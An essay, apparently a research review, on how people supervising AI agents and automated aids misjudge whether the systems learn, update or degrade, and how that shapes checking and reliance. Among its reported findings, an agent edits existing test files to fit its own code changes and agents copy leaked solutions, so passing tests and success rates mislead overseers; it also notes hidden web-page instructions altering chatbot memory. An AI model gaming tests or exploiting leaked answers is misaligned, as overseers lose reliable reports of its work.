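If the doctor and the machine agree, she does what they both suggest. If they disagree, she follows the machine when her estimate of its accuracy is high and her own opinion when that estimate is low. When the estimate is in between, she either orders a biopsy only when both favour it or orders one when either does, depending on the costs and accuracies involved. She learns whether the machine was right about a patient only if that patient has a biopsy. Otherwise her estimate stays the same, an effect known as verification bias.

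An invented example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a better machine recommends a biopsy for 90 per cent of the patients who need one and 10 per cent of those who don't, while a worse machine does so for 70 per cent and 30 per cent. Each recommended biopsy that proves necessary multiplies the odds that the machine in use is the better one by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, while each needless biopsy divides those odds by three.

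Now suppose that the doctor has the better machine and trusts it fully, and that 100 of her next 1,000 patients need a biopsy. The machine will recommend about 90 necessary biopsies and 90 needless ones. Her trust falls because each needless biopsy lowers it more than each necessary one raises it. She never checks the 810 healthy patients for whom the machine correctly recommended no biopsy, though they provide most of the evidence in its favour.

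As her trust falls, she goes back to her own opinion. She then performs some biopsies that the machine advised against, finds that it was often right, and starts to trust it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that her estimate goes up and down like this forever when few enough patients need a biopsy, which with these numbers means less than about 33 per cent.

If most patients need a biopsy, she may come to trust a bad machine. Suppose she has the worse machine, trusts it, and sees 1,000 patients, 800 of whom need a biopsy. Following its advice, she performs 560 necessary biopsies and 60 needless ones, and her trust rises. She never learns about the 240 patients she wrongly sent home on its advice. With these numbers, once more than about 65 per cent of patients need a biopsy, she may become permanently convinced that the worse machine is better than she is, or she may reach the right answer,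 depending on which cases she happens to see. Between 33 and 65 per cent, she eventually judges either machine correctly.

Neither failure requires prejudice against machines. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, makes this point about *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs at least as well. A supervisor who keeps overruling a good machine may have seen an unrepresentative sample of its work. The model also covers a doctor who gives extra weight to the machine's mistakes. If she gives them enough extra weight, she can permanently reject a better machine, but she can also avoid adopting a worse one.

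Both failures disappear if the doctor sees every patient's outcome. They also disappear if she makes full use of the patients she didn't check, for instance by considering how often the machine recommends a biopsy and how often it agrees with her. Few people would do that unaided. For an operator, the practical equivalent is to check some of the invoices the agent passed as well as those it flagged. If she opens only the flagged ones, she will find every needless flag but none of the errors the agent missed.

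This is a mathematical result about how an idealised supervisor judges whether a machine is better than a person. The machine never changes, and the doctor knows that. An operator who thought her agent might be learning could have the same swings in confidence and attribute them to changes in the agent. Nobody appears to have tested this inference from the model.

Feedback may not be enough to stop people from being persuaded by an unhelpful AI assistant, even when they get it every time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which AI assistants tried to talk participants out of their answers to questions. A consistently unhelpful assistant persuaded participants who were unsure of their answers 61 per cent of the time, despite feedback showing that it was unhelpful. Its success rate fell to 21 per cent, not significantly above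 chance, only among participants who were initially very confident and received the feedback.

### How a changed model can seem the same

An operator who knows how often her agent is right may still miss a change in which kinds of cases it gets wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. It is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes errors on elderly patients, where the doctor has no reason to look for them. If a fifth of her patients are elderly and all the errors fall on them, the new version is wrong about one elderly patient in ten.

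To measure how far an update disrupts what users know, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A score of 1 means that the new version makes no new errors. The doctor's update would score at least 93/95, or about 98 per cent, because the new version makes only two errors in every hundred cases. But the score counts all cases equally, and the doctor needs to know whether the new errors fall where she has stopped checking. Under a stricter definition, an update is *locally compatible* with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the user trusted the old version and it was right. The doctor's update does not meet this definition.

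Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates with a game in which crowdworkers labelled objects as defective or not. They had help from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80 per cent of the time. Accepting Marvin's label earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed for them, which earned and cost nothing. Accepting every label would earn nothing on average, so players could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

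Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85 per cent of the time. For some players, the new version made errors on only some of the objects that the old one had got wrong, such as small blue squares. These players did better after the update. For others, it made errors on new kinds of objects, and these players did worse than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80 per cent. Their results settled again as they learned the new pattern. They had the advantage of finding out about a wrong label at once, because it cost them money, whereas an operator may not hear about a wrongly booked invoice until the supplier complains.

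The researchers also measured compatibility on real data. They trained programs to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. More data always improved the programs' overall performance, but compatibility ranged from 40 to 76 per cent. In the worst case, an updated program for predicting hospital deaths got 60 per cent of the cases wrong that its predecessor had got right. Using 25 times as much data is a drastic update, so routine retraining may well introduce fewer new errors. Penalising new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of performance.

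These programs were much simpler than today's language models, but the same thing can happen when a vendor replaces one chatbot model with another. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, a 2026 test of AI tools for teachers, researchers gave Google's Gemini the same twelve classification tasks twice, seven weeks apart, and Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash in between. Gemini got seven of the twelve right both times, but its behaviour on individual tasks had shifted, which the researchers call "invisible drift". With so few tasks, some of the shift could be ordinary variation between runs. Another tool, Coteach, became less accurate over the same period. Its maker doesn't publish which model it uses, so the researchers couldn't tell whether an update was responsible, and an operator who noticed a similar decline would have the same difficulty.

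Philosophical work has since named the problem *update opacity*. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), it is most acute for users who already know a system well and feel confident about how it performs. Their experience, which should make them better at supervising the system, goes out of date when the system changes. *Update Opacity* (2026) extends the idea beyond new versions of a model to changes in the system around it, including recalibration, a redesigned interface and updates to software the system depends on. Any of these can change the system's outputs or what they mean to the user. An operator who checks only whether the vendor has released a new model could miss all of these changes.

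Even an operator who knows about an update may draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), summarising earlier research, notes that users often assume an update is an improvement, and often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. A notice that the model has changed might therefore reassure an operator who ought to check it.

Checking a sample of the work may not reveal the problem quickly either. Suppose an update raises the error rate on one supplier's invoices from 2 per cent to 10, and the operator checks one in five of them. After 50 invoices, the agent will have got five wrong on average. The operator will have checked ten, and there is a 35 per cent chance that all ten were right.

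### How an agent can change during a session

An agent can also become less reliable without an update, as its session gets longer. In the long sessions that Froger and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 became less consistent on software tasks, but its steady average hid this. The share of tasks that a model solved on every attempt fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set. For DeepSeek v4 Pro, it fell by 8.4 to 16.3 percentage points. The share of tasks that a model solved at least once barely changed, so the models could still solve about as many tasks in long sessions, but less consistently.

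An average can hide this. For example, one agent might always solve the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fail the other 20, while another has an 80 per cent chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both average 80 per cent, but if each task is attempted three times, the first agent solves 80 tasks all three times and the second only about 51. An operator can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but not the second, because it is equally likely to fail on any of them.

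The agents also changed how they worked. On the software tasks, DeepSeek v4 Pro edited existing test files 542 times in long sessions, compared with 56 times when it started each task afresh. It was adapting the tests to fit its own broad changes to the code. Developers use tests to check whether a change has broken something, so an operator who looked only at whether the tests passed could easily miss the problem. A smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, went from about 3.5 rounds of testing per task to about 1.1, and its success rate dropped from 45.8 to 25.6 per cent.

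Some of these shifts followed events that an operator would probably not notice. When the software replaced a long history with a summary, DeepSeek v4 Pro temporarily put in more effort. Its output rose from 29 to 46 per cent of the fresh-start level over the next two tasks, but its success rate did not recover. Froger and colleagues do not separate the effects of lost information, outdated assumptions and reduced effort. They also studied agents without human supervisors, so their results show that agents can change in ways that an average hides, but not how often operators miss those changes.

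One accident during the research shows how such a change could look like learning. In a trial run that the researchers excluded from their results, a configuration mistake left the correct solutions in the code's hidden history. Agents in long sessions found them during the early tasks and had a 100 per cent success rate by the third. Agents that started afresh never exploited the mistake, because each reset erased what they had found. Someone watching only the success rate would have thought the agents in long sessions had mastered the job, when they were copying the answers.

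Stored memory can also change without the operator's involvement. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports on an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, who had explicitly asked for only 4 per cent of them. Third parties can alter what a system remembers, for example by hiding instructions in a web page's "Summarize with AI" button.

### Owners of a learning thermostat

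People had trouble judging whether a product was learning long before chatbots. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had bought a Nest, the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Ten of the households also joined a three-week diary study. The Nest took about a week to build a heating and cooling schedule from its owners' adjustments, then kept adapting it. Its Auto-Away feature changed the temperature when the thermostat had detected no movement for about two hours.

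Some owners couldn't tell whether the Nest had stopped learning. One wrote in his diary that he didn't know if it had finished or was still picking up patterns. Another found that it had stopped learning his settings after he deleted some temporary changes from its schedule. He hadn't worked out why, and said it was "probably my fault".

A third owner thought he had taught the Nest something by accident. In the first weeks, Auto-Away often came on while he was at home, and he pressed the thermostat to show he was there. Later it came on less often than he wanted, and he suspected he had corrected it too many times. Months afterwards he decided the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting movement. His first theory was reasonable, because the maker advertised the Nest as a product that learns and the theory fitted everything he had seen until then.

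Other owners were slow to discover that the Nest had changed or stopped working properly. One was happy with it in February 2012 but by August was thinking of removing it. He had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter during a visit, and the Nest had treated this as a daily preference. Two months after installing hers, another owner found that Auto-Away had not worked for several days during the hottest week, so the air conditioning had been cooling an empty house.

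These were home owners with little at stake beyond comfort and an energy bill, and those who agreed to take part may have been unusually interested in the product. Most were technically skilled, and many were software developers, so a lack of general technical knowledge doesn't explain their confusion. The manufacturer had not published the details of how the Nest learned. Owners could see the schedule and a record of when the heating and cooling had run, but not the reasons for the Nest's changes. At first, many checked the schedule and the record for anything odd and corrected the settings. Once they had settled on a schedule, most paid less attention, although the Nest kept adapting unless they had switched that feature off.

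## How the belief that a system improves affects monitoring

The thermostat owners who stopped looking at their schedules risked some comfort and a higher energy bill, but an operator who stops opening invoices may let through errors that cost her employer far more. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its true error rate warrants. An operator who wrongly believes that her agent is improving has a reason to become complacent, because she expects fewer errors every month. But people also tend to check less as they get used to a reliable system, whatever they think about learning, so a fall in checking is not enough to show that an operator believes the system is improving.

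### Complacency, trust and automation bias

An operator who checks less is not necessarily complacent. Checking one invoice in ten may be too little or more than necessary, depending on how often the agent is wrong and how much its errors cost.

Complacency concerns what a person does, so it also differs from trust, which is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help her in an uncertain situation. The two don't always go together. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators do several simulated flight tasks at once, with automation available for each. How much they said they trusted the automation did not predict how much they used it, but they were more likely to accept a prompt to use it when their workload was high. With so few people, the study could have missed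 a moderate effect of trust, but the result is still a reason to look at what operators check instead of asking how much they trust the agent.

*Automation bias* means giving an automated system's advice too much weight in a decision. The operator shows this bias if she opens an invoice, sees the supplier's note that "R" means reverse charge, and still accepts the agent's "reduced rate". She did check the invoice, so this isn't complacency in the usual sense. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat the two as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central role.

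In an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed faults and offered to repair them. The students could check each diagnosis by opening the relevant readings, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 students accepted it. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the reading had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway.

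Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". Those four students would have seemed careful if judged only by which readings they opened, and an operator could seem more careful than they were from a log of opened invoices.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking an item pays when leaving it unchecked would cost more, on average, than the check itself:

check if: believed error rate × loss per error > cost of a check

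Suppose the invoice agent gets 8 per cent of invoices wrong and nothing the operator types changes that. An uncaught error costs the company £200. Checking an invoice costs £4 of her time and catches any error. Checking is therefore worthwhile whenever the error rate is above 2 per cent (£4 divided by £200), so she should check every invoice.

But she believes that the agent learns from her corrections and that its error rate falls by a fifth every week. She therefore thinks the rate is 8% × 0.8^t after *t* weeks.

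| Weeks since she began | Error rate she believes | Loss she expects per unchecked invoice | Does a £4 check seem worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | £16.00 | Yes |
| 2 | 5.1% | £10.24 | Yes |
| 4 | 3.3% | £6.55 | Yes |
| 6 | 2.1% | £4.19 | Only just |
| 7 | 1.7% | £3.36 | No |

In week 7 she stops checking. She has applied the rule correctly, but with the wrong error rate. Each unchecked invoice actually costs the company £16 on average, £12 more than a checked one. With 500 invoices, the department loses £6,000 a week.

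She also stops seeing the evidence that could correct her, much as the doctor in de Vericourt and Gurkan's model never learned about the patients she sent home. Continuing to check 20 invoices a week would cost only £80. Over four weeks she would expect to find about six errors if the rate were still 8 per cent, but only one if it had fallen to 1.7 per cent.

If the agent really improves by a fifth every week, she is right to stop checking. In week 7 she saves 64p on each invoice, or about £320 a week, and by week 12 she saves about £1,450 a week. A colleague who assumed the agent wasn't improving and checked every invoice would waste that money.

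The agent might also improve, but more slowly than she thinks. If its error rate falls by 5 per cent a week, it takes 28 weeks to drop below 2 per cent, and checks are still worth making until then. Stopping them in week 7 would be 21 weeks too early and would cost about £32,000 in total.

An unnecessary check costs at most £4, but skipping a check costs £12 if the error rate is still 8 per cent, so an operator who is unsure should lean towards checking. In week 7, if the rate must have either fallen to 1.7 per cent or stayed at 8 per cent, she should stop checking only if she is at least 95 per cent sure that it has fallen. A short run of correct invoices cannot justify that much confidence on its own.

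The rule is a simplification, since real checks miss some errors. If her checks caught only half of them, checking would be worthwhile only when the error rate was above 4 per cent, and an operator with the same belief who knew this would stop checking in week 4. Improving her checks would then be more useful than continuing them for longer.

### How checking changes with experience

In at least some experiments, people check less as they gain experience with an automated aid. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 university students act as operators of a surveillance drone for 100 ten-second rounds. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target and also looked for human figures in a set of four photographs, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. An automated aid announced "danger" or "safe" for each set of photographs and was right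 in 80 of the 100 rounds. Nobody told the students how reliable the aid was, but they received feedback on their own performance after every round.

In the first 25 rounds, the students acted on a "danger" warning without looking at the photographs 29 per cent of the time, and accepted "safe" without looking 44 per cent of the time. In the last 25 rounds, these figures rose to 54 and 65 per cent. Students varied widely by the end, when 20 of the 41 accepted "safe" unchecked more than 90 per cent of the time and six did so less than 10 per cent of the time. For "danger" warnings, about 15 students were at each extreme. Schuler and Yang conclude that most people eventually either follow an aid or discard it, though their measure would also count a student who looked at the photographs after every warning as discarding it.

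It is doubtful whether this was complacency. The students' average score for detecting threats barely changed, from 102 points in the first quarter to 99 in the last, while their score for tracking the circle rose from 156 to 202. They lost little by checking less and gained time for the other task. They may have worked out how good the aid was. Some may have thought it was improving, but Schuler and Yang did not ask them.

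*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) provides clearer evidence of harm. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. Their monitoring got worse as they gained experience with the system. They also trusted a more reliable system more and monitored it less well. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that appears to cover the same two studies, also reports that monitoring declined more with experience when the monitoring task was mentally demanding.

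Operators find few errors when they check a reliable system. An operator who checks 500 invoices a week finds about 40 errors if the error rate is 8 per cent, but only about one every two weeks if the rate is 0.1 per cent. At the lower rate, she could easily stop paying attention without forming any opinion about whether the agent learns.

Manzey and colleagues thought that such a decline might reinforce itself. When an aid gives correct advice, people trust it more and check it less, and if nothing bad happens, they check it even less. The results only partly support this. Two groups of 22 students worked with the aid for four half-hour blocks, during which it correctly diagnosed 20 faults. Students who had not seen it fail opened 92 per cent of the readings they needed, and this did not fall significantly over the two hours. In an earlier experiment, 56 students seemed to become more efficient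 rather than neglectful, as they gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but unnecessary and still opened more than 90 per cent of the necessary ones.

The other group of 22 had seen the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start. They opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings and kept this up even as their trust in the aid recovered. Across the whole experiment, 2 of the 44 students who had seen a failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. A longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Among the students who had not seen a failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 3 of 22 after 20.

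These students had two practice sessions and knew how to verify a diagnosis, and the experiment lasted only hours. An operator has much more time to slip into checking less. But the results are a reason not to assume that more experience always means less checking. They also suggest that one memorable failure can matter more than a long run of successes, a finding that trainers have used to counter complacency.

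### Tesla drivers and two kinds of automation

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users between February and June 2022 for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. On average, the users had used Autopilot, which Tesla designed for highways, for 27 months. Most also had FSD Beta, an unfinished system that drove on city streets under the driver's constant supervision, and had used it for about eight months.

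Drivers became complacent with Autopilot over time. They relaxed their hands, feet and eyes, and some let their minds wander or fell asleep. Some fixed weights to the steering wheel so that the car would register hands on it. A mistaken belief about the system's abilities doesn't fully explain this, because those drivers knew they were defeating a safeguard.

FSD Beta had the opposite effect. Drivers found it stressful because they had to be ready for unsafe behaviour at any moment. Tesla had warned them that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". The comparison is imperfect because city streets are harder than highways and drivers had less experience with FSD Beta. Tesla had also chosen many of the users for their high safety scores, and Nordhoff and colleagues recruited participants through online communities of enthusiasts.

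Still, the contrast helps to separate the belief that a system will improve from the belief that it is already good. A driver can expect an unfinished product to be much better in a year and think it dangerous today, and today's error rate should determine how closely she watches. Likewise, an operator who began by thinking that her agent got 30 per cent of invoices wrong, and expected that rate to fall by a fifth every week, would keep checking until week 13. A belief in improvement is most likely to cause complacency when the operator already thinks that the system is fairly good.

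### Supervising AI agents

Research on people who supervise AI agents is newer and relies heavily on self-reports. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 25.2 per cent of survey respondents said their attention to agents was limited or had declined over time. That figure combines people whose attention fell with people who never paid much. Another 30.8 per cent said they reviewed changes step by step. Interviewees adjusted their oversight to the risk, the complexity of the task, the time available and their trust in the agent. Several didn't always read the reasoning an agent displayed because there was too much of it.

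*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives similar reasons. Participants relaxed their oversight when the stakes seemed low or when they were short of time, uninterested in the task, or confident in the AI. Some did this deliberately, to save effort for other work. In other cases they did it without noticing at the time, for example by repeatedly asking the AI to fix a problem and checking only whether the final result worked. One participant felt pressure to use AI tools because others were using them.

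Confidence in the AI could include a belief that it is learning, but the other reasons for skipping checks don't depend on that belief. Someone who skips a check because of a deadline would also skip it with an agent that doesn't learn.

People can also check a system differently as they gain experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's measurements of how people use its agents, which suggest that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step. If an operator counted only approvals, this change would look like a decline in oversight. But interruptions can replace approvals only if they come in time to stop serious errors, and counting interruptions does not show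 how many errors were missed.

The same document describes *approval fatigue*, which both Anthropic and Perplexity identify as a core weakness of confirmation prompts. Users start to approve out of habit and stop examining what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising an agent also weakens the abilities that supervision requires. One programmer in *Looks Fine to Me* reported a similar effect: "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". If that is right, an experienced operator may check less, and less effectively, even if she is certain that her agent never learns.

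### Noticing when a reliable system gets worse

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how far a system has to deteriorate before someone watching it notices. It analyses an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Participants first learned how reliable the aid was, either 75 or 90 per cent. Over the next 100 inspections, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, with no announcement. Participants verified each result and pressed a "Failure" button when they thought the aid had become less reliable. Each participant completed this procedure 12 times under different conditions.

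Tan and colleagues then estimated how large a fall had to be for someone to have a 50 per cent chance of reporting it by the end of the 100 inspections. The fall had to be 4.6 percentage points for the aid that began at 90 per cent and 2.5 for the one that began at 75. They suggest that people who have seen a system work well attribute its first errors to chance.

People were quicker to suspect the weaker aid whether or not it had changed, so the lower figure does not mean that they judged it more accurately. According to the same statistical model, a typical participant had a 31 per cent chance of reporting a failure by the end when the weaker aid had not changed, compared with 9 per cent for the stronger one.

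If the stronger aid fell by 10 points, which doubled its error rate, the modelled chance that a participant would report the decline was about 14 per cent after 20 inspections and 94 per cent after 100. These participants were looking for a decline and checked every result. An operator who expects improvement is not looking for a decline and may check only a fraction of the work, so she would probably take even longer to report one, though the experiment did not vary what people expected.

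### Separating a belief in learning from experience

The studies of monitoring over time show that people can come to check a system less, but they don't show that a belief in learning contributes to the decline. Students in the drone experiment used an aid whose overall accuracy was constant, and nobody told them that it would improve. Autopilot users had years of good experiences with the system. To isolate the effect of the belief, an experiment would have to vary what people believe about the system's learning, keep its actual reliability constant and measure how often they check it.

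*The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information* describes similar experiments on beliefs about reliability. Researchers told people that an automated aid was 90, 75 or 60 per cent reliable, when it was always 75 per cent reliable, and had them use it over two days in one experiment and four in another. At first, people believed the figure they were given. Those told 90 per cent had corrected their view after the first day, while those told 60 per cent underestimated the aid until the end. But the groups differed little in how they used it. Under a strict reading of the checking rule, people who think an aid is wrong 40 per cent of the time should treat it differently from people who think it is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The result suggests that what people are told about a system may change their opinion of it without changing how they use it.

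*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) comes closest to addressing learning itself. In its first experiment, 107 crowdworkers reviewed what they thought was an AI system for finding human faces in photographs, over three rounds of 30 images. The researchers had prepared all the system's answers in advance so that 80 per cent were right in every round.

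The researchers told some participants that the system would update itself between rounds using their feedback, and made the claim more believable with a 45-second pause for the "update". They told the others that their answers would go to the researchers for quality control. In two of the experiment's four conditions, participants could also correct the system's errors by redrawing the boxes around faces, while in the other two they only marked each answer right or wrong.

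Telling people that the system was learning had no significant effect on how accurate they thought it was, how much they trusted it or how far they thought it had changed. On average, participants thought it had become less accurate by the third round. Those who redrew the boxes viewed its change more negatively than those who only marked answers. Honeycutt and colleagues think spending longer on an error makes it easier to remember.

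This is evidence against the idea that people soon think better of a system after hearing that it learns. But it is weak evidence about monitoring, because every participant had to judge every image and so could not check less. Participants may also have only weakly believed that the system was learning. When asked whether it used their feedback correctly, people in the "update" conditions gave an average answer of 4.7 out of 7, which is only slight agreement. The whole task took about 11 minutes. The researchers also reused data from an earlier study for two of the four conditions, so they did not assign everyone to a condition at the same time.

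In two further experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues had people review a program that sorted textbook passages into computer science and history. It too was right 80 per cent of the time throughout, but participants in every condition, including those who gave no feedback, thought it became more accurate. People can evidently think a fixed system is improving without anyone suggesting it, though here the impression depended more on the task than on what they had heard about learning.

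A limited search found no experiment that varied whether people believed a system was learning, held its reliability constant, and measured how much they checked its output. Smith-Renner and colleagues told crowdworkers that an email classifier would be updated, but measured the workers' expectations, not their checking. Experiments with advisers that improve over time examine how far people follow advice rather than whether they look for errors.

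Such an experiment would have to run for some time. In the invoice example, an operator who believes the system learns behaves like one who doesn't for the first seven weeks, because checking seems worthwhile to both. A study lasting an afternoon could find no effect even if the belief later cost £6,000 a week. The experiment would also need to give participants a real reason to skip checks, such as paying them for the time they save and charging them for the errors they miss.

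A study should also record where people check after they correct an error. Suppose an agent misreads one supplier's tax code and the operator corrects it. If she thinks the agent does not learn, she will probably check that supplier's next invoice with particular care, but if she thinks it has learned from the correction, she may regard that supplier as the safest on her list. The students who saw the life-support aid fail stayed careful for two hours, but they could not correct it and so had no reason to think the fault had gone. A belief in learning might remove the caution that an early failure produces. An experiment could test this by telling half the participants that their correction had taught the system something.

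## How apparent learning affects reliance and delegation

An operator who thinks her agent learns from its mistakes has a reason to keep using it after it makes one. But in a series of experiments, people stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Both reactions affect *reliance* (how far a person acts on a system's output instead of her own judgement) and how much work she delegates to the system.

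### Giving up on an algorithm after an error

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well past students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. In a practice stage, participants saw the true results for 15 students alongside the model's predictions, their own, or both. A fourth group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for 10 more students.

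People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in the studies that used this task, and nearly twice as large in two studies where people ranked American states by number of air passengers. But participants who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Across the five studies, the 741 people who saw both the model's predictions and a person's were, as a group, among the least likely to choose the model, even though it did better for 610 of them. Seeing a person's larger errors did not make participants significantly less willing to rely on that person.

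In four of the studies, participants also compared the model with the human forecaster on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). Average ratings were 3.7 to 3.9 for learning from mistakes and 3.6 to 3.9 for getting better with practice. Dietvorst and colleagues collected these ratings only to explore possible causes, so they don't prove that believing humans learn better caused people to avoid the model. The researchers suggested that people might use algorithms more if someone convinced them that algorithms can learn.

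Participants in the second study rated themselves well ahead of the model at improving with practice. They were right about the model, which was a fixed formula, but they overestimated themselves. All 206 saw their own results as well as the model's, yet they hardly improved. Their predictions missed by an average of 29.1 percentiles in the practice rounds and 28.6 in the paid rounds that followed.

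### How people can hold both beliefs

Many of the crowdworkers who sorted emails about sport expected a fixed model to improve, whereas these participants thought humans were better at improving. The findings are compatible, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Someone who thinks humans learn better from mistakes may still expect a model to learn a little.

People may also expect some systems to learn and others to stay the same. Dietvorst and colleagues described their algorithm as a statistical model that "thoughtful analysts" had put together, which sounds like a finished product. Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants about a machine-learning model. An operator could regard the tax formula in a spreadsheet as fixed and still expect her invoice agent to learn.

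Her belief about a single system can change too. Suppose she corrects a tax code on Monday and expects the correction to last. When the same error returns on Tuesday, she may decide that the agent can't learn anything, and take back work that it does well. That would also be a mistake if the agent would have followed the correction had she written it in its instruction file. This reversal is a guess, because neither study followed people after a correction failed.

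Algorithm aversion may have causes unrelated to learning. One theory is that people expect algorithms to be perfect and lose faith in them when they are not. In one of the studies, participants who had seen no predictions thought the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only about 6 right. But Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note that more recent research has contradicted the older evidence for this theory.

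### Watching an adviser improve

If people abandon algorithms because they think algorithms can't improve, seeing one improve should make them more willing to use it. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Watch Me Improve* with 452 American crowdworkers, who imagined that they managed a call centre and forecast how many calls it would receive on a given day. Participants knew that an average day brought 5,000 calls, and they had six facts about each date, such as the day of the week and recent sales. They made eight practice forecasts, seeing the true number after each, and then a ninth that partly determined their pay.

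Each participant had an adviser labeled either "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software." Some participants first saw the adviser's forecasts in the ninth round. The rest saw them in every practice round, where those forecasts either improved steadily or did not improve. This made six groups of 68 to 89 people. The expert and the software gave identical forecasts and differed only in their label.

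For the ninth forecast, participants made a first estimate, saw the adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. Berger and colleagues used these three numbers to calculate the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance towards the adviser's estimate that a person moves:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 5,000 calls, sees advice of 6,000 and settles on 5,600 has moved 600 of the 1,000 calls between their first estimate and the advice, so the weight is 60 per cent. The weight is zero if the person ignores the advice and 100 per cent if they adopt it. It can fall outside that range if someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it, and the researchers kept such answers.

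| What participants had seen of the adviser | Average weight given to the "expert" | Average weight given to the "software" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing before the final forecast | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Eight forecasts that did not improve | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Eight forecasts that improved | 54.9% | 63.6% |

People who had watched the software make errors without improving gave its advice about half as much weight as people who had never seen it forecast. Among people who had watched it improve, most of that loss disappeared. Improvement did not raise the weight people gave a human expert, perhaps because they already assumed that experts learn.

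These averages are imprecise because each participant made only one forecast that counted. Even the 17-point gap between the unfamiliar expert and the unfamiliar software could be due to chance, but the 24-point gap between the improving and the non-improving software was statistically significant.

### Whether the extra reliance was reasonable

The improving adviser had a higher average error than the adviser that did not improve, 6.3 per cent compared with 5.5 per cent. Its error fell from 12.0 per cent in the first round to about 4.5 per cent in the last, when the other adviser's error was also 4.5 per cent. Someone who judged both by their whole record would have relied more on the adviser that did not improve.

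But participants had to judge how good the ninth forecast would be, and early errors are weak evidence of that if an adviser has really changed. Over the last four rounds, the improving adviser's error averaged about 4.8 per cent and the other's averaged above 5 per cent, so it was reasonable to give the improving adviser somewhat more weight.

A rough calculation suggests how much more. If a person's errors and the adviser's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate mixture of their estimates gives the advice this weight:

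best weight = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (adviser's error)²)

In a pretest, people's own forecasts were wrong by 5.5 per cent on average. Advice with the same expected error should therefore get a weight of 50 per cent, and advice with an expected error of 4.5 per cent should get 60. Participants gave the non-improving software's advice a weight of 40 per cent and the improving software's advice 64. On these assumptions, they weighted the improving software's advice about right and gave the other software's advice too little weight.

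They would have been wrong to expect the improvement to continue at its early pace. The error fell by 4.2 percentage points between the first two rounds but by only about 0.1 between the last two.

Participants in this experiment had seen improvement for themselves, which is different from only believing that a system learns. An operator would be wrong to react as they did if her agent was fixed and only seemed to improve, for instance because her invoices got simpler.

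### Recommending an AI that has improved

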